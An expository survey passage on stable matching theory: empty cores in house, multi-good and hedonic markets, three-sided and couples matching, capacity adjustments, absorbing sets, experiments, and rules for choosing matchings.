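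Their simulations suggest that the core is rarely empty. In 1,439 of 1,440 simulated markets, no extra donors were needed for an exchange that achieved the largest possible number of transplants and that no group of hospitals could block. The remaining market needed at most two.

Kidney exchange programmes don't look for stable exchanges. They typically maximize transplants first and then apply further criteria, such as favouring short swaps or patients who are hard to match. When Csáji and Nguyen applied rules of this kind, the chosen exchange was open to blocking in up to 35 percent of markets for some settings. Adding at most three altruistic donors was always enough to find a stable exchange that did equally well on the programme's criteria. In these markets, instability usually came from how the programme chose among the possible exchanges.

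### Owners who don't mind

Under a stricter test, a coalition also blocks if some members gain and none loses. In a marriage market with ties, there may be no matching that passes this test, and Shapley and Scarf knew that the same can happen in a house market. Suppose Adam would be equally happy to swap with Bruno or Carl, who both want only his house. If he swaps with one, he and the other can block, because the other would gain and Adam would lose nothing. Allocations that pass the stricter test form the *strong core*, which is empty in this example, and the ordinary core is then called the *weak core*.

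The stricter test has a practical justification. Roth and Postlewaite (1977), in *Weak versus Strong Domination in a Market with Indivisible Goods*, discuss an example of Shapley and Scarf's in which people given a weak core allocation want to trade again as soon as they have moved in. The same thing can happen in the three-person ring if 3 would rather keep his own house than have 2's. Suppose 1 and 2 swap, with no limit on swaps. Person 1 has his favourite, and 3 won't accept 2's house, so no coalition can make all its members better off. But person 2 now owns 1's house, which 3 wants, and 3 owns the house that 2 wants. They swap, and everyone ends up with their favourite.

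The weak core includes the first allocation because person 1 would have to take part in the three-way swap from the start, and he gains nothing from it. The strong core excludes that allocation because he loses nothing from the swap either.

Roth and Postlewaite proved that when nobody is indifferent between houses, the strong core contains exactly one allocation, the one produced by top trading cycles. In the six-person example, Carl, Dora and Emil can give each other their favourite houses. Any allocation that gives one of them a different house is outside the strong core, because the three could trade among themselves so that someone gains and nobody loses. Once they have left, the same reasoning applies to Adam and Bruno, and then to Finn.

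This allocation is also the only one that market prices can support. If the houses in the first cycle cost 3, those in the second 2 and Finn's house 1, then everyone can afford the house they get by selling their own, and every house they prefer costs more.

Indifference is a bigger obstacle to stability when swaps are short. When Klimentova and colleagues let patients rank some kidneys as equal and limited swaps to two pairs, none of their 50 pools of 400 pairs had an exchange that passed the stricter test.

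### Owners who care who gets their house

Families who exchange homes for the summer have reason to care who moves in, because they will get the house back, whereas people who sell or permanently swap their houses have little reason to.

Suppose three families rank one another's houses as in the ring, and swaps can be of any length, but each family will lend its home only to the family whose home it is using. Perhaps they think guests are more careful with a house when its owners are staying in theirs. No family will then agree to the three-way swap, in which 1 uses 2's house, 2 uses 3's and 3 uses 1's. Only two-way swaps are left, and the core is empty.

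There may be no stable arrangement even if the families would accept the three-way swap. Suppose each prefers it to staying at home, but likes it less than a direct swap with either of the others. Any two families would then leave the three-way swap for a direct one, and the direct swaps are unstable for the same reason as before.

Top trading cycles fails here because a trade now affects the owner through both the house he gets and the guest he takes in. The balancedness proof matched people with houses, so it doesn't account for guests. The roommates problem is an extreme case, since whoever Adam gets as a roommate also gets Adam.

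### Owners of several goods

The house market also assumes that each person wants a single item. Echenique and colleagues show how the core can be empty without this assumption, with an example of three people who each own a left shoe and a right shoe and want one of each.

| Owner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam's left, Bruno's right | Carl's left, Adam's right | His own pair |
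| Bruno | Bruno's left, Carl's right | Bruno's left, Adam's right | His own pair |
| Carl | Adam's left, Carl's right | Carl's left, Bruno's right | His own pair |

Adam and Bruno can swap right shoes, which gives Adam his first choice and Bruno his second. Bruno and Carl can swap right shoes, which gives Bruno his first choice and Carl his second. Carl and Adam can swap left shoes, which gives Carl his first choice and Adam his second. These preferences form the same ring as in the roommates problem.

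Three-way trades are allowed but would not help, because Adam and Carl both need Adam's left shoe for their first choice, and Bruno and Carl both need Carl's right shoe. Running top trading cycles separately for left and right shoes does not work either, because how much a person likes one shoe depends on which other shoe goes with it. The balancedness proof fails for the same reason. If Adam spends half his time with his first choice and half with his second, we can match each kind of shoe to people separately, but Adam may end up with his own left and his own right, which he likes less than either choice.

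*Market with Two Types of Indivisible Good* (2003) reviews house markets in which owners can also pay one another. If each owner has one house, the core is never empty. In more complicated markets of this type, the core can be empty despite the payments. As with pairs dividing money, this happens exactly when dividing goods or partnerships into fractions could raise the total value.

Without payments, Echenique and colleagues found several conditions that guarantee a non-empty weak core:

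- *Each person regards every item as either good or bad*, and wants as many good items as possible. Someone who owns five things and wants three of yours may trade in any quantity. The balancedness proof works again, because when every good item counts the same, only the number of good items matters.
- *Items belong to categories, such as houses, cars and boats*, and each person can use at most one from each. Within a category, every item is either acceptable or not, and people want an acceptable item in as many categories as possible.
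- *Larger groups can always match what smaller ones achieve*, and nobody is indifferent between two different bundles. If one coalition can give its members certain bundles and another coalition can do the same for its own, the two together must be able to give everyone something at least as good. Someone who belongs to both coalitions needs only the worse of his two bundles.

The economist Hervé Moulin asked in 2014 whether markets with categories always have a non-empty core. They don't if people rank the items within a category more finely. In an example by Hideo Konishi, Thomas Quint and Jun Wako with four people and two categories, the core is empty even though each person values a bundle at the sum of its two items' values.

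The shoe market fails the third condition. Adam and Bruno can give Adam his first choice by trading, and Bruno and Carl can give Carl his second. If all three traded, Adam would need his own left shoe and Bruno's right shoe for his first choice. Both bundles that Carl prefers to his own pair include one of those shoes, so he would have to keep his own pair.

Echenique and colleagues also consider a weaker kind of stability for markets where these conditions fail. In the *pairwise bargaining set*, an objection by two people doesn't count if one of them and a third person could respond with a counter-objection. Suppose Adam and Bruno have swapped right shoes, and Bruno proposes to swap with Carl instead. Adam would get his own pair back and could offer Carl the left shoe that Carl wants most. Carl would then leave Bruno, who would be worse off than if he had stayed with Adam. If Bruno foresees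 this, he has a reason not to leave.

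## Teams, couples and three-sided matching

Members of a band or a research team care about who else is in it, whereas owners who swap houses, even in large groups, care only about the house they end up with. In a *hedonic game*, each player cares only about which coalition he belongs to, and ranks the coalitions he could join. An outcome divides all the players into coalitions, and it is in the core if no other coalition would suit all its members better than their current ones. A roommates market is a hedonic game in which no coalition has more than two members.

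### A café, a bakery and two workers

Pycia's *Stability and Preference Alignment in Matching and Coalition Formation* (2010) gives an example with two firms and two workers. We can call the firms a café and a bakery, each run by its owner, and the workers Ines and Jon. Either firm can hire one worker or both. A fixed rule divides whatever a team earns, so nobody can attract a colleague by offering a larger share.

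| Team | Total | Owner's share | Ines's share | Jon's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café with Ines | 27 | 13.1 | 13.9 | – |
| Café with Jon | 25 | 13.9 | – | 11.1 |
| Café with both | 27 | 9.4 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| Bakery with both | 43 | 18.6 | 13.0 | 11.4 |

The bakery earns at most 1 with fewer than two workers, and the other three people earn nothing alone.

If the bakery hires both workers, the café owner and Ines would do better together. If the café hires only Ines, its owner would rather have Jon, who has no good alternative. If the café hires only Jon, the bakery owner can win him back by also hiring Ines, who has little or nothing. If the café hires both, its owner and Ines would each get more without Jon. In every other division, the café owner and Ines can do better by forming a team, so the core is empty.

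This market has two sides, firms and workers, yet it contains a ring of three teams, whereas every ring in a marriage market has an even number of couples. The café owner belongs to both of the café's possible teams, Jon belongs to one of them and to the bakery team, and Ines belongs to the other and to the bakery team. The ring can close after three steps because a team of three can connect to the next team through either worker. *Firm-worker hypergraphs* (2022) shows more generally that whenever the possible teams contain an odd ring, apart from certain trivial kinds, some preferences leave the market without a stable matching.

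### Conditions that restore the core

The core can be empty even when players have simple preferences. Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez, in *Core in a Simple Coalition Formation Game*, found that this can happen when players care only about the size of their group, or when each player gives every other player a score and ranks groups by the sum of their members' scores.

Their *top-coalition property* does guarantee a stable division. It requires that in every set of players, some coalition is the favourite of all its members among those the set could form. The greedy procedure for shared rankings of pairs then works for groups too. We let that coalition form, remove its members and repeat with the rest. The café market lacks the property because the café owner most wants the team with Jon, Jon most wants the bakery team, and Ines most wants the café team without Jon.

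A weaker version of the property lets some members of the coalition prefer a different one, provided that any coalition they prefer includes a more content member of the original. Suppose Ada's first choice is to play in a trio with Ben and Cleo, Ben's is a duo with Ada, and Cleo's is a duo with Ben. No coalition is the favourite of all its members, but the trio is stable. Ben can't form his preferred duo without Ada, who has her favourite, and Cleo can't form a duo without Ben, who prefers the trio to a duo with Cleo.

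Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002), in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*, proposed two other conditions. The first, *ordinal balance*, adapts Scarf's balancedness to groups. It requires that, for every balanced family, the players can be divided into whole coalitions so that each is at least as happy as in the worst of his coalitions in the family. This guarantees stability for the same reason as in Scarf's theorem. An unblocked fractional arrangement can be replaced with whole coalitions that leave no player worse off than in his worst coalition there, so still no group can block.

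The second condition requires that the players can be ordered along a line so that whenever some coalition can block a division, some group of consecutive players can block it too. Consecutive groups form a normal family, so there is a division into consecutive groups that no consecutive group can block. By the condition, no other coalition can block it either. The condition holds, for example, if people would rather be alone than join a group that skips somebody in the line.

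### When teammates agree

Pycia's condition is that preferences are *pairwise aligned*, meaning that any two people who could be together in two different coalitions agree on which coalition is better, unless one of the coalitions contains everybody. For example, a firm's owner and Ines must agree on whether the firm should hire Jon too.

The condition must hold across all the earnings teams might have. In the café example, no two people disagree in this way at the earnings shown, yet no division is stable. But if the café with both workers earned 39 instead of 27, the same sharing rule would give its owner 14.2 and Ines 13.4. The owner would then prefer to have both workers, while Ines would prefer the 13.9 she gets without Jon.

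Alignment rules out the ring. Suppose a rule always produced aligned preferences and the ring still occurred. The café owner prefers employing only Jon to employing only Ines. We can change the earnings of the café with both workers until the owner ranks that team between the other two. Jon must agree with the owner that the café is better without Ines, and he likes the bakery team better still, so he prefers the bakery team to the café with both. Ines is in both of those teams, so she must agree with Jon. But she likes working at the café without Jon even better than the bakery team, so she ranks it above the café with both. The owner must agree with her, but we chose the earnings so that he prefers employing both workers to employing only Ines.

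Pycia extends this argument to longer rings. If every firm can hire at least two workers but not all of them, and earnings can vary freely, a stable division exists for all possible earnings exactly when the sharing rule always produces aligned preferences. The theorem doesn't cover roommates. Two roommates share only one possible coalition, the pair itself, so they can't rank two shared coalitions differently, and preferences are aligned even in the ring. The proof relies on teams of three to connect one pair's preferences with another's.

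Equal sharing passes the test, because everybody then ranks teams by earnings per head. In the café market the bakery team comes first, with 14.3 each, and it is stable. Nash bargaining, which divides the money to maximize the product of the members' utilities, passes too. It equalizes the ratio of each member's utility to his marginal utility of money across the team. Each member's share rises with this ratio, so all members rank teams by it.

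A stable outcome can lower total earnings, though. Ines is a weak bargainer, and under Nash bargaining she gets 6.7 of the café's 27 but only 6.1 of the bakery's 43. So she joins the café, Jon is left without a job, and the four people together earn 28 instead of 43. The bakery owner could easily pay her more but can't commit to doing so in advance.

### Three sides

Donald Knuth asked whether Gale and Shapley's theory extends to markets with three kinds of participant. Suppose that making a film takes a writer, a director and a composer. The writers are Ada and Ben, the directors Cleo and Dan, and the composers Eva and Hugo. Each person ranks all the films he or she could work on, and these three matter most:

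| Film | Writer | Director | Composer | Who would rather make another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ada | Cleo | Eva | Ada prefers the second |
| Second | Ada | Dan | Hugo | Hugo prefers the third |
| Third | Ben | Cleo | Hugo | Cleo prefers the first |

Everyone prefers the films in the table that include them to any other film. Any two of the three films share a person, so at most one can be made. If the first is made, Ada, Dan and Hugo leave to make the second, since Dan and Hugo could otherwise only make a film outside the table. In the same way, the third film replaces the second and the first replaces the third. If none of the three is made, Ada, Cleo and Eva would all rather make the first. So a three-sided market can have no stable matching, even with only two people on each side.

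Lam and Plaxton (2019), in *On the Existence of Three-Dimensional Stable Matchings with Cyclic Preferences*, review the work that followed Knuth's question. Deciding whether a three-sided market has a stable matching is NP-complete when people rank pairs of partners, whereas Irving's algorithm solves the same problem quickly for roommates. Checking whether a proposed matching is stable is still easy, because even with 100 people on each side there are only a million possible triples, and a computer can test whether any of them blocks it.

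Some three-sided markets always have a stable matching. If writers and directors care first about each other and only then about the composer, we can find one by running deferred acceptance twice, first matching writers with directors and then these couples with composers, using the writers' rankings of composers. Any three people who blocked the result would have to include a writer and a director who are already together, because otherwise one of them would be giving up a better partner. The writer and the composer would then prefer each other to their current matches, which the second round rules out.

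### Men, women and dogs

In the *cyclic* version of the problem, each side ranks only one other side. In the standard example, men rank women, women rank dogs and dogs rank men. A family of three blocks a matching if the man prefers the woman to his present one, the woman prefers the dog to her present one, and the dog prefers the man to its present one.

Stability is easier to achieve in this version because people no longer care about the whole team. If writers care only about directors, the film example has a stable matching. Ada's favourite director is Dan and Ben's is Cleo, so each writer can work with their favourite. No film can then block, because a blocking film needs a writer who gains. Instability can arise only when several writers want the same director.

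Small markets always have a stable matching. Researchers proved this for three men, three women and three dogs in 2004 and for four of each in 2006, and conjectured that it held for any number. *Three-dimensional Stable Matching with Cyclic Preferences* (Pashkovich and Poirrier, 2018) extended the result to five of each and showed that markets of that size always have at least two stable matchings.

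Lam and Plaxton disproved the conjecture a year later. Biró and McDermid had already found a market with no stable matching, but its participants could refuse some partners and stay single. Lam and Plaxton replaced each participant in such a market with a block of 15, the original plus 14 dummies. When the original has no acceptable partner, it ends up in a family inside its own block, which imitates being single even though everybody ranks everybody on the next side. Biró and McDermid's market has 18 participants, six of each kind, so the new one has 270, with 90 of each kind. The same method proves that deciding whether a cyclic market has a stable matching is NP-complete, and it works for any larger number of sides.

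Starting from a smaller market with refusals and three agents of each kind reduces the size of the counterexample from 90 to 45. Lerner (2021), in *Instances of small size with no weakly stable matching for three-sided problem*, reduced it to 20. Whether a weakly stable matching always exists appears to be an open question for sizes from 6 to 19.

Unsolvable markets may still be rare. Lerner cites a proof by Boris Pittel that a random cyclic market with *n* agents of each kind has, on average, at least on the order of *n*² ln² *n* stable matchings. As with roommates, though, a high average doesn't show that most markets have a stable matching.

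### Couples looking for two jobs

Two doctors who live together may want jobs in the same city, so a couple ranks pairs of jobs. Suppose City Hospital and Lake Hospital have one post each. Nora and Omar are a couple and will accept only one pair of jobs, with Nora at City and Omar at Lake. Paula, who is single, prefers City to Lake. City ranks Nora above Paula, and Lake ranks Paula above Omar.

| Outcome | What blocks it |
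|---|---|
| Nora at City, Omar at Lake | Paula and Lake, which ranks her above Omar |
| Paula at Lake | Paula and City, whose post is empty |
| Paula at City | The couple and both hospitals, since City ranks Nora above Paula and Lake's post is empty |
| Nobody hired | Paula and City |

No stable matching exists, even though doctors and hospitals are two separate sides. If Nora and Omar applied separately, Nora would get the job at City and Paula the one at Lake, and that matching would be stable. When they apply together, their two matches become one coalition of the couple and both hospitals, so Lake can undo Nora's match at City by choosing Paula over Omar. The three possible agreements form a cycle because Paula prefers City to Lake, Lake prefers Paula to the couple, and City prefers the couple to Paula.

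The American residency match handles such couples every year, and its organizers redesigned it in the 1990s partly so that couples could submit joint lists. Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson's method adds applicants to the match gradually, and anyone who loses a post applies again further down their list. In the example, the method could repeat the same steps forever. The couple displaces Paula from City, she displaces Omar from Lake, Nora gives up City, and Paula returns there. But in Roth and Peranson's tests on real lists from past years, the method always found a stable matching. Only about 4 percent of the applicants were members of couples.

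Deciding whether a market with couples has a stable matching is NP-hard, so every practical method may miss one that exists. In *Matching Couples with Scarf's Algorithm*, Biró, Fleiner and Irving tested Scarf's procedure, which treats each couple as a single player and each application as a coalition. If the weights it finds are all whole numbers, they describe a stable matching. The researchers used random markets with 500 doctors, 50 programmes and 500 posts, with 1,000 markets for each number of couples. The table shows how many markets each method solved.

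| Couples | Doctors in couples | Roth and Peranson's method | Best of several later methods | Scarf's procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 952 | 976 | 895 |
| 50 | 20% | 701 | 911 | 649 |
| 125 | 50% | 277 | 752 | 356 |
| 200 | 80% | 41 | 281 | 202 |
| 250 | 100% | 3 | 10 | 158 |

Scarf's procedure beat the best of the others only when at least 90 percent of doctors were in couples. Nobody knows how many of the markets were solvable, so the numbers may have fallen both because the methods did worse and because fewer markets had a stable matching. Biró and colleagues ran the procedure only once per market. In one difficult example with eight doctors, one choice of tiny adjustments to people's time led to a half-time solution and another led to the only stable matching, so repeated runs with different adjustments might solve more markets.

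An applicant who needs two places poses the same problem as a couple. Couples will never make up almost all of a residency match, but in some other programmes most or all applicants need two places. Trainee teachers in Hungary usually apply for two subjects at once, and from 2000 to 2005 Scottish doctors had to find both a medical and a surgical post.

### Adding or removing a post

When Scarf's procedure gives a fractional answer, changing the number of posts may make it whole. In the example, each of the three agreements gets half the time, so Paula works half-time at each hospital, Nora half-time at City and Omar half-time at Lake. If Lake gets a second post, it can hire both Omar and Paula while Nora works at City. Paula would still prefer City, but City prefers Nora, so the matching is stable. Adding a second post at City instead, or closing either post, also allows a stable matching,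 though closing a post leaves fewer doctors with jobs.

Nguyen and Vohra (2016), in *Scarf's Lemma & Stable Matching*, proved that any market with couples can be given a stable matching by changing each hospital's number of posts by at most two. These changes never reduce the total number of posts and increase it by at most four, however many hospitals take part.

The fractional solution makes this possible. For every agreement it doesn't carry out in full, some doctor, couple or hospital already has its time or posts filled with options at least as good. Such a hospital stays content if it gets slightly more or fewer doctors from the same agreements, as long as its capacity is reset to the number it gets. Doctors can't take one and a half jobs, so the method keeps each doctor's total exact and puts all the rounding errors on the hospitals.

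*Near-Feasible Solutions to Complex Stable Matching Problems* (Csáji, 2025) covers coalitions in general. If no coalition has more than ℓ members, changing each player's capacity by at most ℓ − 1 is enough for a stable solution to exist, and total capacity also changes by at most ℓ − 1. The first bound comes from a counting argument. Scarf's procedure can end at a corner solution, meaning one that isn't an average of other solutions. In such a solution, there are at most as many fractional coalitions as there are full players in them. Each coalition has at most ℓ members, so at least one of those full players belongs to at most ℓ fractional coalitions.

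That player's fractional shares add up to a whole number between 1 and ℓ − 1. After rounding, he may be in none, some or all of these coalitions, so he can miss his capacity by at most ℓ − 1. We can therefore drop his capacity constraint, find a corner solution to the looser problem, and repeat until no shares are fractional.

For pairs, the bound on the change in anyone's capacity is one. In the three-person ring, one person either stays out or takes two partners. A couple and two hospitals make a group of three, counting the couple as one player, and the bound is two, as in Nguyen and Vohra's theorem. Two posts are a minor adjustment for a hospital that hires fifty doctors, but a hospital with one post might have to close it or add two more.

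Csáji also considers universities whose programmes share quotas. In Hungary, a programme may count towards both its faculty's limit and a national limit on state-funded places in its subject. If each programme belongs to at most ℓ such groups, a stable matching can always be obtained by changing each quota by at most 2ℓ − 1. In the Hungarian case, ℓ = 2, so no quota has to change by more than three places.

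The matchings in these theorems can be hard to compute, because finding the fractional solution to start from is PPAD-hard for couples. Glitzner (2026), in *Near-Feasible Stable Matchings*, reports that Csáji and colleagues found a method that is fast for some special types of couples' preferences and cuts the capacity change per hospital from two to one.

A more basic objection is that the result is stable only for the changed capacities. Glitzner gives an example with five researchers looking for collaborators, where four want two partners each and one wants a single partner. Three of them form a ring, and changing the capacity of any one of the three by one, up or down, makes the market solvable. But that researcher then either has one collaborator too few and still wants another, or has one too many and wants to drop one.

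Glitzner therefore also measures how strongly people want to depart from the result, judged by their original capacities. Minimizing this is NP-hard if capacities can only be reduced. If they can also be increased, it can be done quickly, without changing capacities more than the market requires anyway.

### Very large markets

Duplicating everybody can also remove the fractions, as it did for roommates. Suppose there are two City hospitals, two Lake hospitals, two couples like Nora and Omar, and two Paulas, and nobody minds which copy they get. One couple takes posts at the first City and the first Lake, one Paula works at the second City, and the other Paula works at the second Lake. This matching is stable. The couple without jobs could take the City post from a Paula, but neither Lake hospital would take their Omar, because one has a Paula, whom it prefers, and the other already has an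 Omar. The Paula at Lake can't move to City, because one City hospital has a Nora, whom it prefers, and the other already has a Paula.

The same construction works for coalitions of any size. If the weights in the fractional solution are multiples of 1/4, we need four copies of each player, and a coalition with weight 1/4 forms once. For any coalition that might block, the fractional solution fills some member's time with coalitions he likes at least as much. Every copy of that member is in one of those coalitions, so none would leave for the new coalition.

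Some theorists therefore model a large market as a continuum, with so many people of each type that any fraction can act differently from the rest. *Many-to-many stable matching in large economies* (2026) includes a cyclic roommates market whose types are the points of a circle. This market has stable outcomes. Depending on one parameter of the preferences, people pair with their own type, with the type directly opposite on the circle, or some do one and some the other.

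Real doctors aren't exact copies of one another, so large finite markets need another argument. Fuhito Kojima, Parag Pathak and Roth proved in 2013 that a large random market very probably has a stable matching if couples are few and doctors list only a small number of hospitals. In their model, the number of couples grows more slowly than the square root of the number of hospitals. Short lists leave many hospitals with empty posts. When a couple displaces a doctor, the doctor applies elsewhere and may displace another, but this chain will probably reach an empty post before it returns to a hospital that hired one of the couple. The example with Paula had no other hospitals, so the chain had to come back.

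Itai Ashlagi, Mark Braverman and Avinatan Hassidim showed in 2014 that a large market is likely to have a stable matching even with many more couples than earlier work allowed, as long as couples' share of the market shrinks towards zero. If couples make up a fixed share, the probability that no stable matching exists does not vanish as the market grows. In the roommates problem with random preferences, that probability approaches one.

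## What groups do when no matching is stable

In a market with no stable matching, every matching leaves at least two people who would rather live together than keep their current arrangements. One line of research studies what happens when such pairs keep moving in together. Another looks for a matching that someone in charge could choose anyway.

### Four people who never settle

In Gale and Shapley's market, person 1 most wants to room with 2, 2 with 3 and 3 with 1, and all three rank 4 last. Earlier, we assumed that the two people left behind moved in together immediately. Here, people who lose a roommate stay alone until someone pairs up with them, and only one pair forms at a time. The diagram shows, from left to right, every move the group can make once 1 and 2 are together. Anyone not shown is alone.

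```
1–2 ------------> 2–3 ------------> 3–1 ------------> 1–2 again
   \            /     \            /     \            /
    1–2 and 3–4        2–3 and 1–4        3–1 and 2–4
```

If 1 and 2 are roommates, for example, 2 can leave for 3, or 3 and 4 can move in together first. Even then, 2 and 3 will next leave their roommates for each other.

Four people have ten possible matchings, including those that leave people alone, and the diagram contains six of them. In the other four, either everybody is alone, or person 4 has a roommate and the other two are alone. The group can start in one of these four, but it eventually moves into the diagram and never leaves it.

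Suppose that whenever two different pairs could form next, each is equally likely. When only one pair is matched, person 4 has a one-half chance of getting a roommate at the next step, and he loses that roommate at the step after. The group is therefore in a matching with one pair twice as often as in a matching with two, so over many steps person 4 is alone two thirds of the time. Each of the others is with his favourite a third of the time, with his second choice a third, with 4 a ninth, and alone two ninths.

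### Groups that can settle do

If person 1 ranks 4 second instead of last, the matching 1–4, 2–3 is stable. When 2 and 3 are together and the others are alone, 1 can persuade 3 to leave 2, which continues the cycle, or move in with 4, which ends it. If each possible move always has some chance of happening, the group will eventually reach the stable matching.

Diamantoudi, Miyagawa and Xue (2002), in *Random Paths to Stability in the Roommate Problem*, proved that in every solvable roommates market with strict lists, repeatedly matching randomly chosen blocking pairs leads to a stable matching with probability one. This holds even without Chung's condition that there be no odd preference cycles. Alvin Roth and John Vande Vate had proved the same for marriage markets in 1990.

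The proof takes one stable matching as a target. It shows that from any unstable matching, at most three well-chosen moves increase the number of pairs shared with the target. One move is enough if two people who are partners in the target prefer each other to their current partners. Otherwise, the people whose current partners differ from their target partners form cycles of even length, in which current and target pairs alternate.

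Suppose six people are in the pairs 2–3, 4–5 and 6–1, and the target is 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6. Each of them prefers the next person to the previous one, so 5 would rather be with 6, but 6 prefers 1. Any blocking pair includes somebody who prefers his target partner to his current one, because otherwise it would block the target too. Say this is person 1, and he leaves 6 for somebody outside the circle. Person 6 is then alone and accepts 5, which creates a target pair. If the outsider broke up a target pair to join 1, the new pair only replaces that one. But 5 has left 4 alone, so 4 accepts 3, and even then the group has one more target pair than before.

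For 100 people who all accept one another, the target matching has 50 pairs, so 150 well-chosen moves are always enough. Random moves may take much longer, and the theorem doesn't limit how long. The group also can't always reach every stable matching. In one example by Diamantoudi and colleagues, two couples are already stably matched and a third man and woman are alone. The only possible move is for those two to marry, so the group never reaches the other stable matching, in which the first two couples swap partners.

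When preferences include ties, a group may never reach a stable matching even if one exists. In Chung's example, person 1 is equally happy with 2 or alone, and 2, 3 and 4 form a preference cycle. The only stable matching is 1–2, 3–4. If person 1 starts out alone, he never has a reason to join 2, and the other three keep exchanging partners forever.

The guarantee also fails when larger groups can form. Suppose three people can work in pairs or as a trio. Person 1 most prefers working with 2, then the trio, then working with 3. Person 2 most prefers working with 3, then the trio, then working with 1. Person 3 most prefers working with 1, then the trio, then working with 2. The trio is stable, because any pair that left it would make one of its members worse off. But if the three start with a pair, the trio never forms, because one member of the current pair always has his favourite partner.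 The person left out tempts the other member away, and the pairs cycle as before. The guarantee returns when there is money to divide. Diamantoudi and colleagues cite a proof that a similar process reaches the core in every TU game whose core is not empty.

### Absorbing sets

The six matchings in the diagram form an *absorbing set*. The group can get from any matching in the set to any other through a series of blocking pairs, and no blocking pair takes it out of the set. *The Stability of the Roommate Problem Revisited* (Iñarra, Larrea and Molis, 2007) proposed these sets as a replacement for the core. Because the number of matchings is finite, every market has at least one absorbing set, and the group can reach one from any matching outside them. When the core is not empty and preference lists are strict, each absorbing set is a single stable matching, so the absorbing sets together make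 up the core.

In an unsolvable market, some people may still settle down. One of Iñarra and colleagues' examples has ten people. Persons 1, 2 and 3 form the usual ring, and person 10 wants to be alone. The other six can pair off in three ways that fit into a stable partition:

| Arrangement of persons 4 to 9 | Can the ring disturb it? |
|---|---|
| 4–7, 5–8, 6–9 | Yes, because 7 likes 1 better than 4 |
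| 4–8, 5–9, 6–7 | No |
| 4–9, 5–7, 6–8 | No |

If the six start with the first arrangement, 7 leaves 4 for 1 as soon as 1 is the ring member left alone. Person 4 then wins 8 away from 5, 5 wins 9 away from 6, and 6 wins 7 away from 1. The six now have the second arrangement, in which each of them prefers his partner to everyone in the ring. They stay in these pairs while 1, 2 and 3 go on changing partners. The example has two absorbing sets, one for each undisturbed arrangement, and each contains three matchings.

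To find out who settles, we start from a stable partition and mark all members of its odd rings, since any of them can end up alone. We then mark both members of every pair in which one prefers a marked person to his partner and that marked person would rather have him than be alone, because both members can now end up alone too. We repeat this step until it adds nobody. Everyone still unmarked keeps his partner. Person 10 stays unmarked because he wants no partner. In the four-person market, the ring members would rather have 4 than nobody, and 4 would accept any of them, so we mark all four and nobody settles.

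Stable partitions can differ in how many people they leave settled, and only those that leave the most people settled lead to absorbing sets. Inarra, Larrea and Molis (2013), in *Absorbing sets in roommate problems*, found that every matching in an absorbing set has the greatest possible number of people with no incentive to change partners. If a market has several absorbing sets, they differ only in how these people are paired with one another.

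In a large random market with no stable matching, a few small rings can cause nearly everyone to lose a partner at some point, even though few people need to be without one at any one time. In such a market of 5,000 people, any of roughly 60 ring members can be the one left out, and each person left out can tempt about 70 others away from their partners. Most of the group could therefore be among those who lose a partner in the first step, and nearly everyone else could be in the next.

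Allowing for occasional mistakes doesn't narrow the prediction down. Suppose people sometimes make a move that doesn't benefit them, and these mistakes become increasingly rare. The matchings in which the group still spends a noticeable share of its time are called stochastically stable. According to Klaus, Walzl and Klijn in *Stochastic Stability for Roommate Markets*, these are exactly the matchings in absorbing sets.

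In a roommates market with strict lists, the group always ends at a stable matching if one exists, and otherwise never stops rearranging. With larger teams, both outcomes can be possible in the same market, as the trio shows. *A characterization of absorbing sets in coalition formation games* (2020) contains an example with five absorbing sets of one arrangement each and a sixth of sixteen arrangements, so chance can decide whether the group settles.

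### People searching for partners in a laboratory

All this assumes that people join a new partner exactly when both gain. Molis and Veszteg (2010) tested this in *Experimental results on the roommate problem* by setting up one-sided matching markets in a laboratory. Participants looked for partners in real time, with no central office to match them, and in some markets they had incomplete information. A journal published the paper in June 2026.

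As the theory assumes, participants made and accepted offers only to improve on what they had. But they also made isolated mistakes, which did not disappear with experience or time and often broke up matchings that should have been stable. Markets with incomplete information were especially prone to this.

A single mistake can break up a stable matching. In the solvable version of the four-person market, the stable matching is 1–4, 2–3, and person 2 is with his favourite partner. If 2 accepts an offer from 1, then 3 and 4 are left alone, and the group returns to the old cycle until a move happens to lead out of it again. The proof that a solvable group settles allows for any order of moves, but not for moves that leave the person making them worse off.

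Mistakes did less to prevent stable outcomes in *An Experimental Study of Decentralized Matching* (Echenique, Robinson-Cortés and Yariv, 2024), which studied two-sided markets where participants knew everyone's preferences and could make any offers they liked. Offers became final once nobody had acted for a set period. Stable outcomes were common, and groups most often reached the median stable matching, a compromise between the stable matchings that are best for each side. Because these markets had full information as well as two sides, we can't tell from the comparison how much of the instability among roommates comes from having a single group.

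The outcome of an experiment also depends on how the session ends. In an unsolvable market, someone always has a better offer to make, so the matching never settles if people keep acting. The experiment then needs a deadline, and the final matching is whichever one the group has reached by that time. People may also stop early because they foresee that moving is pointless or because they get tired. A direct test of absorbing sets would have to record the matchings a group passes through and check, for example, whether person 4 is alone for about two thirds of the moves.

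Decisions in a laboratory are also easy to reverse. Students who have signed a lease or moved their furniture may ignore a slightly better offer, so real groups may switch partners less often than the theory predicts.

### Four ways to choose a matching anyway

A housing office can't let students keep moving forever, so it needs a rule for choosing a matching. The rules below all select a stable matching when one exists, or at least allow it, but they give different results for the four roommates. Person 4's ranking of the others did not affect stability, but the results here assume it is 1, 2, 3.

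| Rule | What it allows for the four | Computing it in general |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum stable matching | 1–2, 2–3 or 3–1, with the other two alone | Time proportional to *n*² |
| Fewest blocking pairs | Any matching that gives everyone a roommate | NP-hard |
| Popular matching | 1–4, 2–3 or 1–3, 2–4 | NP-complete to decide whether one exists |
| Bargaining set | 1–4, with 2 and 3 alone | Quick to check a given matching |

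A maximum stable matching is the largest matching in which no two people with partners would rather be with each other than with their partners. Tan's method finds one by leaving out one member of each odd ring. It is fast, and in random markets it leaves out very few people.

At worst, the rule leaves out about a third of a large group, which happens when everybody belongs to a ring of three. It can leave out a larger share of a small group. Among the four roommates, it leaves out half, namely person 3, who belongs to the ring, and person 4, who was alone in the stable partition. A housing office would find it hard to explain to them that they can't share the empty room because 3 would then count as having a partner and would form a blocking pair with 2.

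The rule also doesn't specify which member of a ring to leave out. The choice can be arbitrary if anyone may be left out, but Glitzner and Manlove cite a proof that the problem becomes NP-hard if only certain people may be, for example because the others have already paid their rent.

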